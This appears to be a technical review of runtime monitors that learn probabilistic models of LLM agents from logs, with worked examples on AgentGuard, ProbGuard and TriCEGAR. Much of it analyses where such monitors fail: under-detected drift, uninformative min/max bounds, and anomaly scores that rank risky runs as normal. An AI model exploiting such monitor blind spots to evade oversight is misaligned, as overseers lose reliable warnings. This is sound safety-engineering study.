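# Runtime assurance of AI agents using learned behavioural models: limits and extensions

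## How a monitor learns a model of an agent and computes risk

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as searching files, running programs or moving a robot's arm. Runtime assurance is the evidence and protection that engineers supply while the agent runs. They do this with a monitor, a program that watches the agent and either warns a person or intervenes. Some monitors learn a small probabilistic model of the agent from records of its runs. They use it to compute the chance that the agent will break a safety rule later in the current run, and step in when that chance is too high.

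*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the mathematics behind these monitors to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found it hard to do by hand. Reliability engineers also used the same kind of model to describe ordinary programs long before language models existed, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) draws on that history for agents. Three recent systems apply the idea to agents. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a model while a program-repair agent works. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) predicts violations by household robots and self-driving cars. TriCEGAR learns its states from logs, whereas people write the states for the other two.

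### Why check an agent while it runs

Engineers would rather find faults before release. The strongest form of formal verification proves that no execution of a system's mathematical model breaks a given rule. Something close to this is possible for some agents. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, designed a controller whose program compiles automatically into a probabilistic model. They used the same model for checks at design time and for looking ahead during operation. But the designers had written every plan in the controller's library, and the method assumed known probabilities for sensor reports and action outcomes. A language-model agent has neither a library of plans written by its designers nor these known probabilities. A neural network produces its behaviour, and Koohestani notes that exhaustive verification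 of networks this large is computationally infeasible.

The agent is also random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software issues, with ten runs per issue for each configuration. They changed nothing between the ten runs, but the share of issues solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five of five attempts. Runs differed even with the temperature (the parameter that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) set to zero, which should make a language model deterministic. Rounding, parallel processing and the batching of requests caused these differences, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

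Some of that variation could come from the tools and not the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ruled this out by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, and ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 across repeated runs and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The order of tool calls is regular enough for a monitor to capture with a small model, but it varies enough that the model has to be probabilistic. The tasks were short, mostly two or three calls, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to longer runs by newer agents. Yagubyan also found that variation in the arguments did not predict whether a task succeeded, but it can still matter for safety, because deleting the right folder and deleting the wrong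 one are the same tool call with different arguments.

Users, files and websites also change, and Koohestani argues that a proof that holds before deployment may stop holding once the agent is in the real world. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, compares checks made before, during and after execution. A check before execution can reject a bad plan before anything irreversible happens, but it needs the complete plan, and many agents plan as they go. A check during execution can handle plans made along the way, but it cannot verify actions that the agent has not yet generated. A check after execution is useful for audits but comes too late to prevent harm. Fifteen of the 38 studies checked before execution and eight at runtime. Only one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic models of the kind described here. That count slightly understates the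 field, because a repeat of the search found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard.

Monitors use learned models to assess actions the agent has not yet generated. Classical runtime verification compares a trace with a temporal specification, a rule about the order or timing of events, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the defining task of the field. Such a check can establish that the agent has broken a rule, or that its next action would break one. Wang and Wei call this kind of monitoring reactive. In their example, a rule against car collisions gives little room to intervene once a collision has become unavoidable. A predictive monitor estimates where the run is heading while there is still time to change it. This requires a model of the agent, which the monitor has to learn from logs because nobody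 has written one.

### From traces to a Markov chain

A monitor learns its model from traces, which are the recorded sequences of situations and actions in individual runs. For a tool-using agent, Yagubyan defines a trace as a list of tool calls, each with a name and arguments, followed by the final reply. Traces in this form are far too detailed for counting how often each situation occurs. Two runs hardly ever pass through exactly the same files, messages and memory, so a table of exact situations would have nearly as many entries as observations.

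An abstraction reduces the number of states by mapping each detailed situation to one of a small number of abstract states. Wang and Wei build theirs from predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of answers, and they discard the combinations that cannot occur.

For example, a coding agent might edit a program, run the tests and finally commit the change, which enters it into the project's permanent history. Two predicates are enough to model this: "have the tests passed since the last edit?" and "has the agent committed?" While both answers are no, the agent is in the state Editing. Once the tests have passed, it is in Tested until it commits or edits again. A run ends in a safe commit if the tests had passed since the last edit, and in an unsafe commit otherwise. The model leaves out everything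 else about the run, including which bug the agent was fixing and how it reasoned. This "commit example" is small enough to solve by hand.

The monitor's builder passes the traces through the abstraction and counts how often each state was followed by each possible next state. Suppose the logs contain 200 steps that begin in Editing, of which 120 lead to Tested, 60 leave the agent in Editing and 20 are unsafe commits. Dividing by 200 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In one of Wang and Wei's household models, the same calculation (31 steps out of 184) gives a 16.85% chance that an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on next.

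Plain division assigns probability zero to any step missing from the logs, but a finite sample is weak evidence that a step can never happen. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* and Wang and Wei therefore both add one to the counts before dividing, which is called Laplace smoothing. Wang and Wei add it only to steps that make sense in the domain. A safe commit straight from Editing keeps probability zero because the tests have not passed in that state. The other three counts become 121, 61 and 21 out of 203, and with this much data the probabilities barely change. The example uses the unsmoothed values because they are easier to work with. Suppose that from Tested the logs give 0.9 for a safe commit and 0.1 for a return to Editing.

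| Current state | Next: Editing | Next: Tested | Next: safe commit | Next: unsafe commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tested | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safe commit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe commit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a set of states with a fixed probability for each step from one state to another. The probabilities in each row add up to 1. Each of the two commit states leads only to itself, which is how a Markov chain represents the end of a run.

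Writing the behaviour down in this way assumes the Markov property, namely that what happens next depends only on the current state and not on how the agent reached it. In symbols:

P(next state | current state and all earlier states) = P(next state | current state)

So in the model, an agent on its first edit has the same 0.1 chance of making an unsafe commit on the next step as an agent that has returned to Editing after four rounds of tests. Real agents may not behave like this, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests the assumption. Its procedure fits a second chain in which the next step also depends on the previous state, and keeps the simpler chain unless the second fits well enough to justify its additional parameters.

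A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which the agent picks an action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends on a neighbouring one. Koohestani treats a software agent's tool calls as the actions. For example, the agent chooses to run the tests, which then pass, fail or time out with some probability.

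An MDP therefore separates the agent's decisions from the environment's responses, while the Markov chain combines them. The chain's 0.6 probability of moving from Editing to Tested, for example, reflects both how often the agent runs the tests and how often they pass. If the agent's policy (or strategy) is fixed, meaning how often it picks each action in each state, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

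### Computing the risk

A model yields a risk only for a precisely stated event. Monitors of this kind state the event in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL combines state labels, such as "unsafe", using "and" and "not". Temporal operators describe runs. X means "in the next step", U means "until", F means "at some point from now on" and G means "at every point from now on". These operators can include a limit on the number of steps. The operator P adds a probability bound. For example, the formula P≥0.9 [G not unsafe] holds in a state if runs that start there avoid every unsafe state with probability at least 0.9.

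The query form is more useful for a monitor because P=? [F unsafe] returns the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In an MDP that probability depends on what the agent chooses, so, as Izzo and colleagues explain, there are separate queries for its smallest and largest values, Pmin=? and Pmax=?. These values can be far apart. If the commit example is recast as an MDP in which the agent in Editing can either commit at once or wait until the tests pass, the largest probability of an unsafe commit is 1 and the smallest is 0. Getting a figure in between requires information about how often the agent makes each choice.

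Probabilistic model checking computes such quantities automatically on a given model. AgentGuard uses the program Storm for this and ProbGuard uses PRISM, both of which are mature and general-purpose. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list uses that range from airbags to pacemakers, and an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol involved models with more than ten billion states. These tools can easily handle a model of an agent with four or forty states.

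For the question "will the run ever reach an unsafe state?", the computation comes down to a set of equations, which Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give in their general form for MDPs. In a Markov chain the unsafe state itself has risk 1. The risk of any other state is the average of the risks of the states that can come next, weighted by the probability of each step. Write E for the risk from Editing and T for the risk from Tested. After a safe commit the risk is 0, so the table gives:

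E = 0.6 × T + 0.3 × E + 0.1 × 1

T = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × E

In the last line, T is a tenth of E. Substituting this into the line for E gives E = 0.06E + 0.3E + 0.1, so 0.64E = 0.1 and E = 0.15625. The risk of an unsafe commit is 15.6% from Editing and 1.6% from Tested.

(One small gap in the reasoning deserves a remark. A safe commit leads only to itself, so its own equation reads "risk = risk", and any number satisfies that. Brázdil and colleagues note that the correct values are the smallest ones that satisfy all the equations together, which for a safe commit means zero.)

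The risk from Editing is 15.6%, higher than the 10% chance of an unsafe commit shown in the table, because the 10% applies to a single step and the agent may take that step several times. It runs the same risk again each time it stays in Editing or returns from Tested. If it never returned from Tested, the total would be 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%, and the return path adds the remaining 1.3 points. Tested has no direct route to an unsafe commit, so its 1.6% risk is the chance of returning to Editing multiplied by the risk there. A reactive monitor that checks only for untested commits would report nothing in either state, since the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

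On larger models, tools often start with a risk of 0 in every state except the unsafe one and apply the equations repeatedly. For Editing this produces 10%, 13%, 14.5%, 15.1% and so on, rising towards 15.6%. The figure after each round is also the risk of reaching the unsafe state within that many steps. Brázdil and colleagues point out that until about a decade ago the standard procedure had no sound rule for when to stop, so a tool could stop far below the true value. Newer methods also compute an upper bound that falls towards the true value, and they stop when the two bounds are close.

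All of this is accurate for the model, but the model can differ from the agent. Brázdil and colleagues distinguish systems whose step probabilities are known from systems that one can only sample. A learned monitor involves both cases, because it estimates the probabilities by sampling the agent and then calculates risk as if the estimates were exact.

### From a probability to an intervention

The monitor compares the probability of remaining safe, which is one minus the risk, with a threshold θ. Wang and Wei define θ as the lowest acceptable value of this probability, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The PCTL query for the probability is P=? [G not unsafe]. In the commit example, it is 84.4% from Editing and 98.4% from Tested, so at θ = 0.9 the monitor intervenes in Editing but not in Tested.

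The monitor would do the same at any threshold between those two percentages. If an operator lowers the threshold θ to 0.8, the monitor never intervenes before an unsafe commit has happened. If the operator raises it to 0.99, the monitor intervenes in Tested too. Because the model has only two states before the end of the run, an operator can get only these three behaviours by tuning θ.

With a setting of 0.9, this monitor intervenes at the start of every run, because every run begins in Editing. Without the monitor, 27 out of 32 runs would have ended in a safe commit. Intervening in a run that would have stayed safe is a false alarm. How much a false alarm matters depends largely on how the monitor intervenes.

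Wang and Wei leave open how the monitor should respond when the predicted probability of remaining safe falls below the threshold. It can halt the agent, call in a person, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue. In their example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model estimates a 0.86 probability of remaining safe, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a note giving the rule at risk, the current state and the step that led to the prediction. The agent still chooses its next action. For the coding agent, a similar note could be a reminder to run the tests, which would cause little disruption if the agent was about to run them anyway. Halting the agent in the Editing state would prevent unsafe commits but also safe ones.

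Most of this work can be done before the run. Wang and Wei compute the probability for every abstract state in advance, so the monitor only has to identify the agent's current state and look up its probability. AgentGuard updates its model as the agent works and periodically repeats the calculation, which takes more computation during the run but lets the results reflect changes in the agent's behaviour.

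In the commit example, the states, the probabilities, the property, and the response to the alarm were all assumed, and any of them can introduce error.

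## AgentGuard: a decision process learned while a repair agent works

In AgentGuard, a developer writes the states and properties by hand, and the probabilities come from the agent's behaviour as it works. Koohestani calls this approach Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance. The model changes as the monitor records new steps, so AgentGuard keeps updating its estimate of how likely the agent is to fail, whereas classical verification would prove once that the agent cannot fail.

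AgentGuard runs alongside the agent as an inspection layer. Together, its four components read the agent's raw input and output, translate it into formal events, learn an MDP from those events and check properties on the MDP. Suppose the log of the coding agent in the commit example shows that it ran the tests and they all passed. AgentGuard would translate this into one event, in which the agent took the action "test" in the state Editing and arrived in the state Tested. It would then add this event to its record of where "test" leads from Editing and use the updated probabilities in the next check.

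The developer configures AgentGuard in a YAML file, a plain-text format for settings. Someone also has to write the rules that turn log entries into states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that learns the states from logs, describes these manual rules as costly to develop and sensitive to changes in the agent's tools and memory. For example, if a new version of the coding agent reported its test results under a different name, an old rule could miss them. The monitor would then record the agent as still in Editing when it was in Tested, and would overstate the risk about tenfold.

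A background thread, the AnalyzerThread, passes the current model to the Storm model checker through stormpy, Storm's Python interface. The agent does not have to wait for each result, so it may already have acted by the time a result arrives. To stop an irreversible action, a monitor would have to hold that action back until the check had finished.

### Three queries about RepairAgent

Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs in Java programs. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024), in *RepairAgent*, gave the language model GPT-3.5 a set of 14 tools and let it choose one in each cycle, with a default budget of 40 cycles per bug. In early experiments the agent often explored aimlessly, so they added a state machine that determines which tools are available at each stage. The agent first tries to understand the bug, collects information once it has stated a hypothesis, and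 then tries to fix the bug. It can return to an earlier stage at any time, and it ends the run by declaring success. On 100 bugs, RepairAgent fixed 21 with the state machine and 14 without it, and the version without it cost almost twice as much.

This makes RepairAgent a convenient subject for AgentGuard. RepairAgent's designers had already named its states and listed the tools available in each, which is most of what a developer needs for an MDP. Many other agents can choose any of their tools at every step, so the developer would have to invent the states.

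RepairAgent is also slow enough for a background check to keep up. Bouzenia and colleagues report a median of 920 seconds per bug and an average of 35 tool calls, or roughly 26 seconds per call, nearly all of it spent running tools. A model checker can solve a model with a few states in far less time.

Koohestani proposes three queries for this agent: the probability that it succeeds, the expected number of cycles it needs, and the probability that it never writes a fix.

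The answer to the first query depends on what counts as success. RepairAgent can declare success once it has a fix that passes all the tests, but such a fix can still be wrong. When Bouzenia and colleagues ran the agent on 835 bugs, it found fixes that passed the tests for 186 of them, of which 164 were correct. If the developer labels the agent's final state as "success", the model checker computes the probability of reaching that state, which will be somewhat higher than the probability of a correct repair.

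The second query asks for an average, which requires an addition to PCTL. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe an operator R, which adds up a "reward" along each run and returns the expected total. The reward can also be a cost, and to count cycles the developer assigns 1 to every step. The equations look much like those for risk. In the commit example, write e for the expected number of steps from Editing to the end of the run and t for the number from Tested:

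e = 1 + 0.3 × e + 0.6 × t

t = 1 + 0.1 × e

The solution is e = 2.5 and t = 1.25, so a run lasts 2.5 steps on average. For RepairAgent, a high expected number of cycles would suggest that the agent is likely to exhaust its budget.

The path property in the third query is G not write_fix, which means that the agent never calls write_fix, the tool that applies a patch and runs the tests. This query would detect the aimless exploration that Bouzenia and colleagues saw in their early experiments. But the finished agent calls write_fix more often than any other tool, on average 6 times for bugs that it fixed and 17 times for bugs that it did not. Some runs may have included no attempt, but these averages suggest that RepairAgent usually fails by writing one bad fix after another. The query would miss runs that fail this way.

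AgentGuard is a proof of concept, published as a workshop paper. Koohestani reports no measurements of how many failing repairs the monitor would catch, how early it would catch them, or how many good repairs it would interrupt. The figures of 75% and 25% for the agent's choice between tools are illustrative rather than findings about RepairAgent. The paper introduces them with "for instance" and gives no data to support them.

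### When the agent's choice of tool is left open

A 75/25 split between tools describes the agent's policy, which an MDP does not specify. *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the PRISM model checker, defines Pmin and Pmax as the minimum and maximum probabilities over all possible policies, including any the agent would never follow.

In the commit example, Editing offers two actions. "Test" leads to Tested with probability 2/3 and back to Editing with probability 1/3, while "commit" leads to an unsafe commit. Tested offers "commit", which is safe there, and "edit", which leads back to Editing. As before, the smallest risk from Editing is 0, if the agent always chooses "test" there, and the largest is 1, if it commits at once. The largest risk from Tested is also 1, because the agent could go back to Editing and commit from there.

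So the risk ranges from 0 to 1 in both states. The actual agent commits untested on 10% of its visits to Editing and returns to Editing on 10% of its visits to Tested, which gives the Markov chain of the previous section and a risk of 15.6%. The table shows how much the risk depends on the policy. In the three middle rows, the agent returns from Tested 10% of the time and only the rate of untested commits varies.

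| Policy | Risk from Editing | Risk from Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Never commits untested (Pmin) | 0% | 0% |
| Commits untested 2% of the time | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Commits untested 10% of the time | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Commits untested 30% of the time | 41.7% | 4.2% |
| Always commits from Editing and always returns from Tested (Pmax) | 100% | 100% |

The environment is the same in every row. Pmin and Pmax are both correct, but neither differs between a careful agent and a careless one, or between Editing and Tested.

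The same problem affects the queries about RepairAgent. As long as its model contains a loop of reading and searching, some policy stays in that loop forever, so the maximum probability of never writing a fix is 1. The minimum number of cycles can also mislead. In the commit example, the quickest policy is to commit immediately, which takes one step but is the most dangerous thing the agent can do.

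Koohestani and colleagues interpret the open choice as uncertainty about which tools the deployed agent will select, and treat Pmin and Pmax as lower and upper bounds on its behaviour. They suggest that a monitor could warn when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. They describe such bounds as conservative indicators of risk, but I think "conservative" is the wrong word for the minimum probability of failure.

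That minimum is the model's most optimistic figure, because it assumes the agent always makes the safest choice. A warning based on it fires only when the risk of failure would exceed the chosen threshold even with those choices.

In the commit example, such a warning never fires, however often the agent commits without testing. Suppose instead that the test script is faulty and each test run has a 5% chance of pushing the unfinished change into the permanent history, with the chance of staying in Editing reduced to match. Even the most careful policy then carries a 7% risk from Editing, so a warning set at 5% fires. It fires for careful and careless agents alike because the fault is in the environment. This can be useful to know, because somebody would have to repair the script and a reminder in the agent's prompt would not help. But the warning cannot replace an estimate of what this particular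 agent is likely to do.

The TriCEGAR prototype supports two queries, the minimum probability of failure and the maximum probability of success. Both assume the best possible choices. If every run ends in either success or failure, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the second query adds no information.

The maximum probability of failure has a different weakness when a monitor learns its model from logs. It accounts only for actions that the agent has already taken in a given state. Koohestani and colleagues use plain frequencies and leave out of the model any step missing from the logs. The maximum risk is therefore 0 until the agent first commits without testing, because the model contains no route to an unsafe commit, and 1 afterwards.

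A monitor could avoid both extremes by also using the logs to count how often the agent picks each tool. These frequencies fix the policy and turn the MDP into a Markov chain with a single risk. That figure would no longer be valid if an update to the language model changed the agent's choices, even if the tests still passed as often as before. The MDP is still worth keeping because its range from Pmin to Pmax would remain valid after such an update.

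### Drift, and how quickly the model forgets

Learning during operation should help with drift, meaning a change in the agent or its surroundings after the monitor learned its model. How much it helps depends on how the monitor treats old data. If the monitor only keeps adding to its counts, old behaviour continues to affect the estimate.

Suppose the coding agent has visited the Editing state 1,000 times and committed untested code on 2% of those visits. An update to its language model then raises the rate to 20%. After another 100 visits, the counts include 20 untested commits from before the update and 20 from after it. The estimated rate is 40 out of 1,100, or 3.6%, which is less than a fifth of the current rate.

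With the other probabilities unchanged, the model then estimates the risk from Editing at 5.9%, while the true figure is 29.4%. A monitor with the threshold θ = 0.9 would not intervene, since it computes a 94.1% probability of remaining safe. It would intervene only if the estimated probability of an untested commit rose above 6.25%. On average, the estimate based on the counts reaches that level only about 310 visits after the update, when the agent has made about 62 unsafe commits.

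A sliding window counts only the most recent visits. It adapts faster, but its estimates are noisier because they use less data. The table compares cumulative counting with two windows in this example. The last column gives the chance that the estimate is above 6.25% at a given moment before the update. The agent is still behaving well at that point, so an intervention would be unjustified.

| Visits counted | Visits after the update until the average estimate passes 6.25% | Unsafe commits by then | Chance of exceeding 6.25% before the update |
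|---|---|---|---|
| All | 310 | 62 | close to 0 |
| Last 100 | 24 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Last 20 | 5 | 1 | 6% |

The window of 100 looks like a good compromise here, but only because the example has one large jump and a state that the agent visits often. A rarely visited state could take months to fill its window, and by then the oldest entries might no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

Gradual or repeated change is harder to track. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2019) includes an experiment in which the probabilities rise and fall periodically. When they were estimated as if they were fixed, the estimates converged towards the average over time, which may be wrong at almost every moment. Forgetting old data let the estimates follow the change, but with a delay, because the probability had changed again by the time enough new samples had come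 in.

A program can also try to choose the window length itself. *Evolving Markov Chains* (2024) tested this on synthetic data that switched between five Markov chains with four states each. Short fixed windows did better when each chain lasted a short time. The adaptive method, ADWIN, did worse than the fixed windows because it missed changes and kept lengthening its window. ADWIN looks for changes in how often each value occurs and ignores the order of the values. Suppose an agent that alternates between reading and editing starts to read twice and then edit twice. Its transition probabilities change considerably, but it still spends half its steps on each activity, so a detector that looks only at the overall shares would find no change.

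### The limits Koohestani names

Koohestani lists three limits of AgentGuard: the hand-written states, the cost of repeated checking, and the lack of support for several agents.

Hand-written states are laborious to define and can be too coarse. RepairAgent has one state for trying to fix a bug, but Bouzenia and colleagues found that on bugs it eventually fixed, 44% of its write_fix calls produced a patch that passed the tests, compared with about 7% on the others. A model with a single state for fixing would use the average weighted by number of calls, roughly 10%, for every bug. That is too low for the bugs the agent can fix and too high for the rest. A developer could split the state, for example by the number of failed attempts so far, but would first have to suspect that the number matters.

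Splitting states means each check needs more computation, and AgentGuard has to repeat its checks because the model keeps changing. For simple properties, such as reaching an unsafe state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the computation grows polynomially with the size of the model. But the model can grow exponentially with the number of predicates, since each additional predicate may double the number of states.

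The length of a run is less of a problem. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to agent plans for realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions. The methods they reviewed build a model from the plan, so a longer plan means a larger model. AgentGuard's model grows with the number of states and tools, so a run of 500 steps through four states still needs only four states. This is an advantage in principle, but Koohestani does not test AgentGuard on runs of that length.

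An MDP has only one decision-maker, which is a problem when there are several agents. If two coding agents work on the same program, the second can edit it just after the first has run the tests. In the first agent's MDP, that edit is a random event in the environment, with a fixed probability learned from the logs. The probability becomes wrong once the second agent changes its habits, perhaps in response to the first. For such cases, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use stochastic games, in which each agent makes its own choices.

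## TriCEGAR: states learned from logs instead of written by hand

TriCEGAR learns its abstract states from the agent's logs, so nobody has to rewrite the rules that define them whenever the agent's prompts or tools change. CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method that starts with coarse states and splits those that lead to a wrong conclusion. Koohestani and colleagues' prototype learns an initial set of states but does not yet refine them.

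### From snapshots to a tree

Each time the agent calls a tool, TriCEGAR records the tool, its arguments, its result and the current values of selected variables. Some variables describe the task and stay constant, such as the number of the issue the agent is fixing. Others are flags, such as whether the tests have passed. The rest track the run, such as the number of steps and errors and the size of the change.

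A developer still chooses which variables to record. This is less work than writing the states by hand, but TriCEGAR cannot use a distinction that the recorded variables do not capture. The prototype also cannot form predicates from text, so it cannot use the meaning of a user's message or of the agent's own notes.

The abstraction is a predicate tree, which works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each snapshot starts at the top and follows the branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf is one abstract state. The questions can compare a number with a threshold ("more than three edits?"), read a flag ("have the tests passed?") or check whether a collection is empty.

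To choose the questions, TriCEGAR looks for the one that best predicts the agent's next tool call. It measures the uncertainty about that call by its entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the tools, and p is the share of snapshots in which the agent calls that tool next. Entropy is 0 if the next tool called is always the same and 1 if it is equally likely to be either of two tools. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two groups after it.

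Suppose the log of the commit example contains 20 snapshots, and TriCEGAR compares two questions that each split them into groups of ten.

| Snapshots | Next: test | Next: commit | Next: edit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Tests passed: no | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Tests passed: yes | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| More than three edits: no | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| More than three edits: yes | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.36 |

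The question about tests has an information gain of about 0.75 bits, compared with only 0.05 bits for the question about edits. TriCEGAR therefore splits on the tests and recovers the states Editing and Tested, which no one had named. It then repeats the procedure inside each group until no remaining question has a gain above a set minimum.

In the procedure Koohestani and colleagues describe, each variable can appear only once along a branch. If a tree has already separated runs with more than three edits, it cannot later split that group to separate runs with more than ten. This keeps the tree small, but it would be a handicap in modelling an agent such as RepairAgent, whose chance of success may keep falling as failed patches accumulate.

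TriCEGAR uses the leaves as the states of an MDP and the tools as its actions, and estimates the step probabilities from the counts. It also stores the sequences of abstract states and tool calls in a trie, a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a path. The monitor can then quickly check whether any logged run began with a given sequence and find the corresponding snapshots.

### The anomaly score

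TriCEGAR also uses the MDP to detect unusual runs. It calculates the likelihood of the current run by multiplying the MDP's probabilities for each step, given the state and the tool the agent chose. In practice it adds the logarithms of these probabilities, because their product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

Each step can only lower a run's likelihood, so a long normal run may score lower than a short strange one. Koohestani and colleagues therefore compare runs at checkpoints, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps. At step 10, the monitor takes all past runs with at least ten steps, scores only their first ten, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log-likelihoods. It warns if the current run scores below μ − zσ, where z sets how strict the test is.

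If the scores follow a normal distribution, z = 1.645 flags 5% of normal runs at each checkpoint. A normal run that reaches three checkpoints has a 5% to 15% chance of at least one false alarm, depending on how closely the three scores are related. Runs that end before the first checkpoint are not checked while they are under way.

A bigger weakness is that the score leaves out how often the agent chooses each tool. In the MDP for the commit example, an agent in Editing that commits at once always arrives at an unsafe commit, so this step has probability 1. If the logs contain even one such commit, the run gets the highest likelihood possible. A run in which the tests fail four times, then pass, and the agent commits safely has a likelihood of (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or 0.8%. The score would therefore rank the careful run as far more suspicious than the dangerous one. Including the agent's choices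 would reduce the likelihood of the unsafe run to 10% and that of the careful run to 0.4%, so the ranking would still be wrong, because an unlikely run isn't necessarily unsafe.

Koohestani and colleagues tried the score on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline runs of random file operations, varying the length and the ratio of reads to writes, and tested the monitor on 1,000 anomalous runs. The monitor found both types of anomaly but gave many false positives on read/write ratios, probably in part because the baseline runs already differed in this ratio. The score is also poorly suited to judging the ratio, since it rates the outcomes of reads and writes, not how often the agent chooses each. Because the operations were random, the test provides little evidence about language-model agents, which choose each action in response to what they have just read.

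### Refinement by counterexample

TriCEGAR takes its name from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from the verification of ordinary programs. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) describe it as a loop in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. A model checker examines a coarse abstract model and, if it finds a violation, returns a counterexample showing how it occurs. The procedure then checks whether the original system can behave this way. If so, the system has a real fault. Otherwise, the procedure splits the abstract states responsible for the counterexample and repeats the loop.

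For a non-probabilistic system, a counterexample can be a single path to an unsafe state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) defines a counterexample as spurious if it does not exist on the concrete level. For example, a script might always run the tests before it commits. An abstraction that ignores test results has to allow a path to an untested commit, but the script's code rules that path out, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the predicate "have the tests passed?" to the abstraction removes it.

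In a probabilistic system, a single path is often not enough to show a violation. Suppose the rule for the commit example is that at most 10% of runs may end in an unsafe commit. The direct path, an unsafe commit on the first step, has a probability of exactly 10% and does not break the rule. The path with one more edit before the commit adds 3%, and together the two paths break it. In *Probabilistic CEGAR*, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang showed how to apply refinement to probabilistic systems whose states come from predicates. Chadha and Viswanathan then showed that a set of paths cannot express every violation in an MDP. They instead use a small MDP that breaks the rule as the counterexample, which is valid only if the original system can reproduce its behaviour. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known, but they give a fast algorithm for finding one from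 which no part can be removed without losing the violation.

All of this requires a model of the original system, and a language-model agent does not come with one. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) faced the same problem with industrial control systems in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*. Their tool, LAR, learns a Markov chain from logs. It checks each counterexample by collecting new runs of the system until it can decide, within a chosen probability of error, whether the counterexample's paths are likely enough to break the rule's limit. If they are not, LAR finds the step whose probability the model overstates most, then looks for a predicate that separates the situations where the system took that step from those where it did not.

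In their experiments, coarse states gave badly wrong estimates. With only the predicate "has the bad event happened?", every learned model gave a probability of 1, while the true values ranged from 9% to 64%. Such a model puts runs that have ended safely in the same state as runs still in progress, so the small chance of the bad event repeats forever. The commit example would have the same fault if it merged safe commits with Editing. Refining the states helped a great deal. For a protocol that hides who sent a message and has about two million states, LAR needed only six states to estimate the chance of exposure at 8.8%, against a true 8.6%.

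TriCEGAR's planned test is weaker because it checks the logs instead of running the agent again. It treats a counterexample as spurious if no logged run follows its steps. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about behaviour the agent has not yet shown.

A finite log leaves out many things that an agent can do. In the commit example, the agent might pass the tests, return to Editing, edit again, pass the tests, return once more and then commit untested. This sequence has a probability of about 1 in 9,300. A log of 1,000 runs has roughly a 90% chance of omitting it, and the test would then classify it as spurious. Splitting states would not improve the model, which was already correct.

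The prototype does not include this test or the splitting that would follow it, as Koohestani and colleagues leave probabilistic refinement to future work. It records runs, builds the first tree and the MDP, performs model checking and computes the anomaly score. It also rebuilds the model periodically to include newer runs, but a new tree built the same way can repeat the old one's mistakes.

Even the full loop would check a model only when the model's estimated risk is too high. This is enough in classical refinement, because the abstract model allows everything the original system can do. Koohestani and colleagues argue similarly that if TriCEGAR's model satisfies a property, so do all the observed traces. That is true of properties such as "no run ever reaches an unsafe state", but not of probabilities, because a learned model averages over the situations it merges, and the average can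 be too low for some of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on a simulated water-treatment plant, LAR estimated a 22.7% chance of a tank running too low, while long simulations gave 33.3%. LAR accepted the model because its estimate was under the test's limit.

### How merged states hide risk

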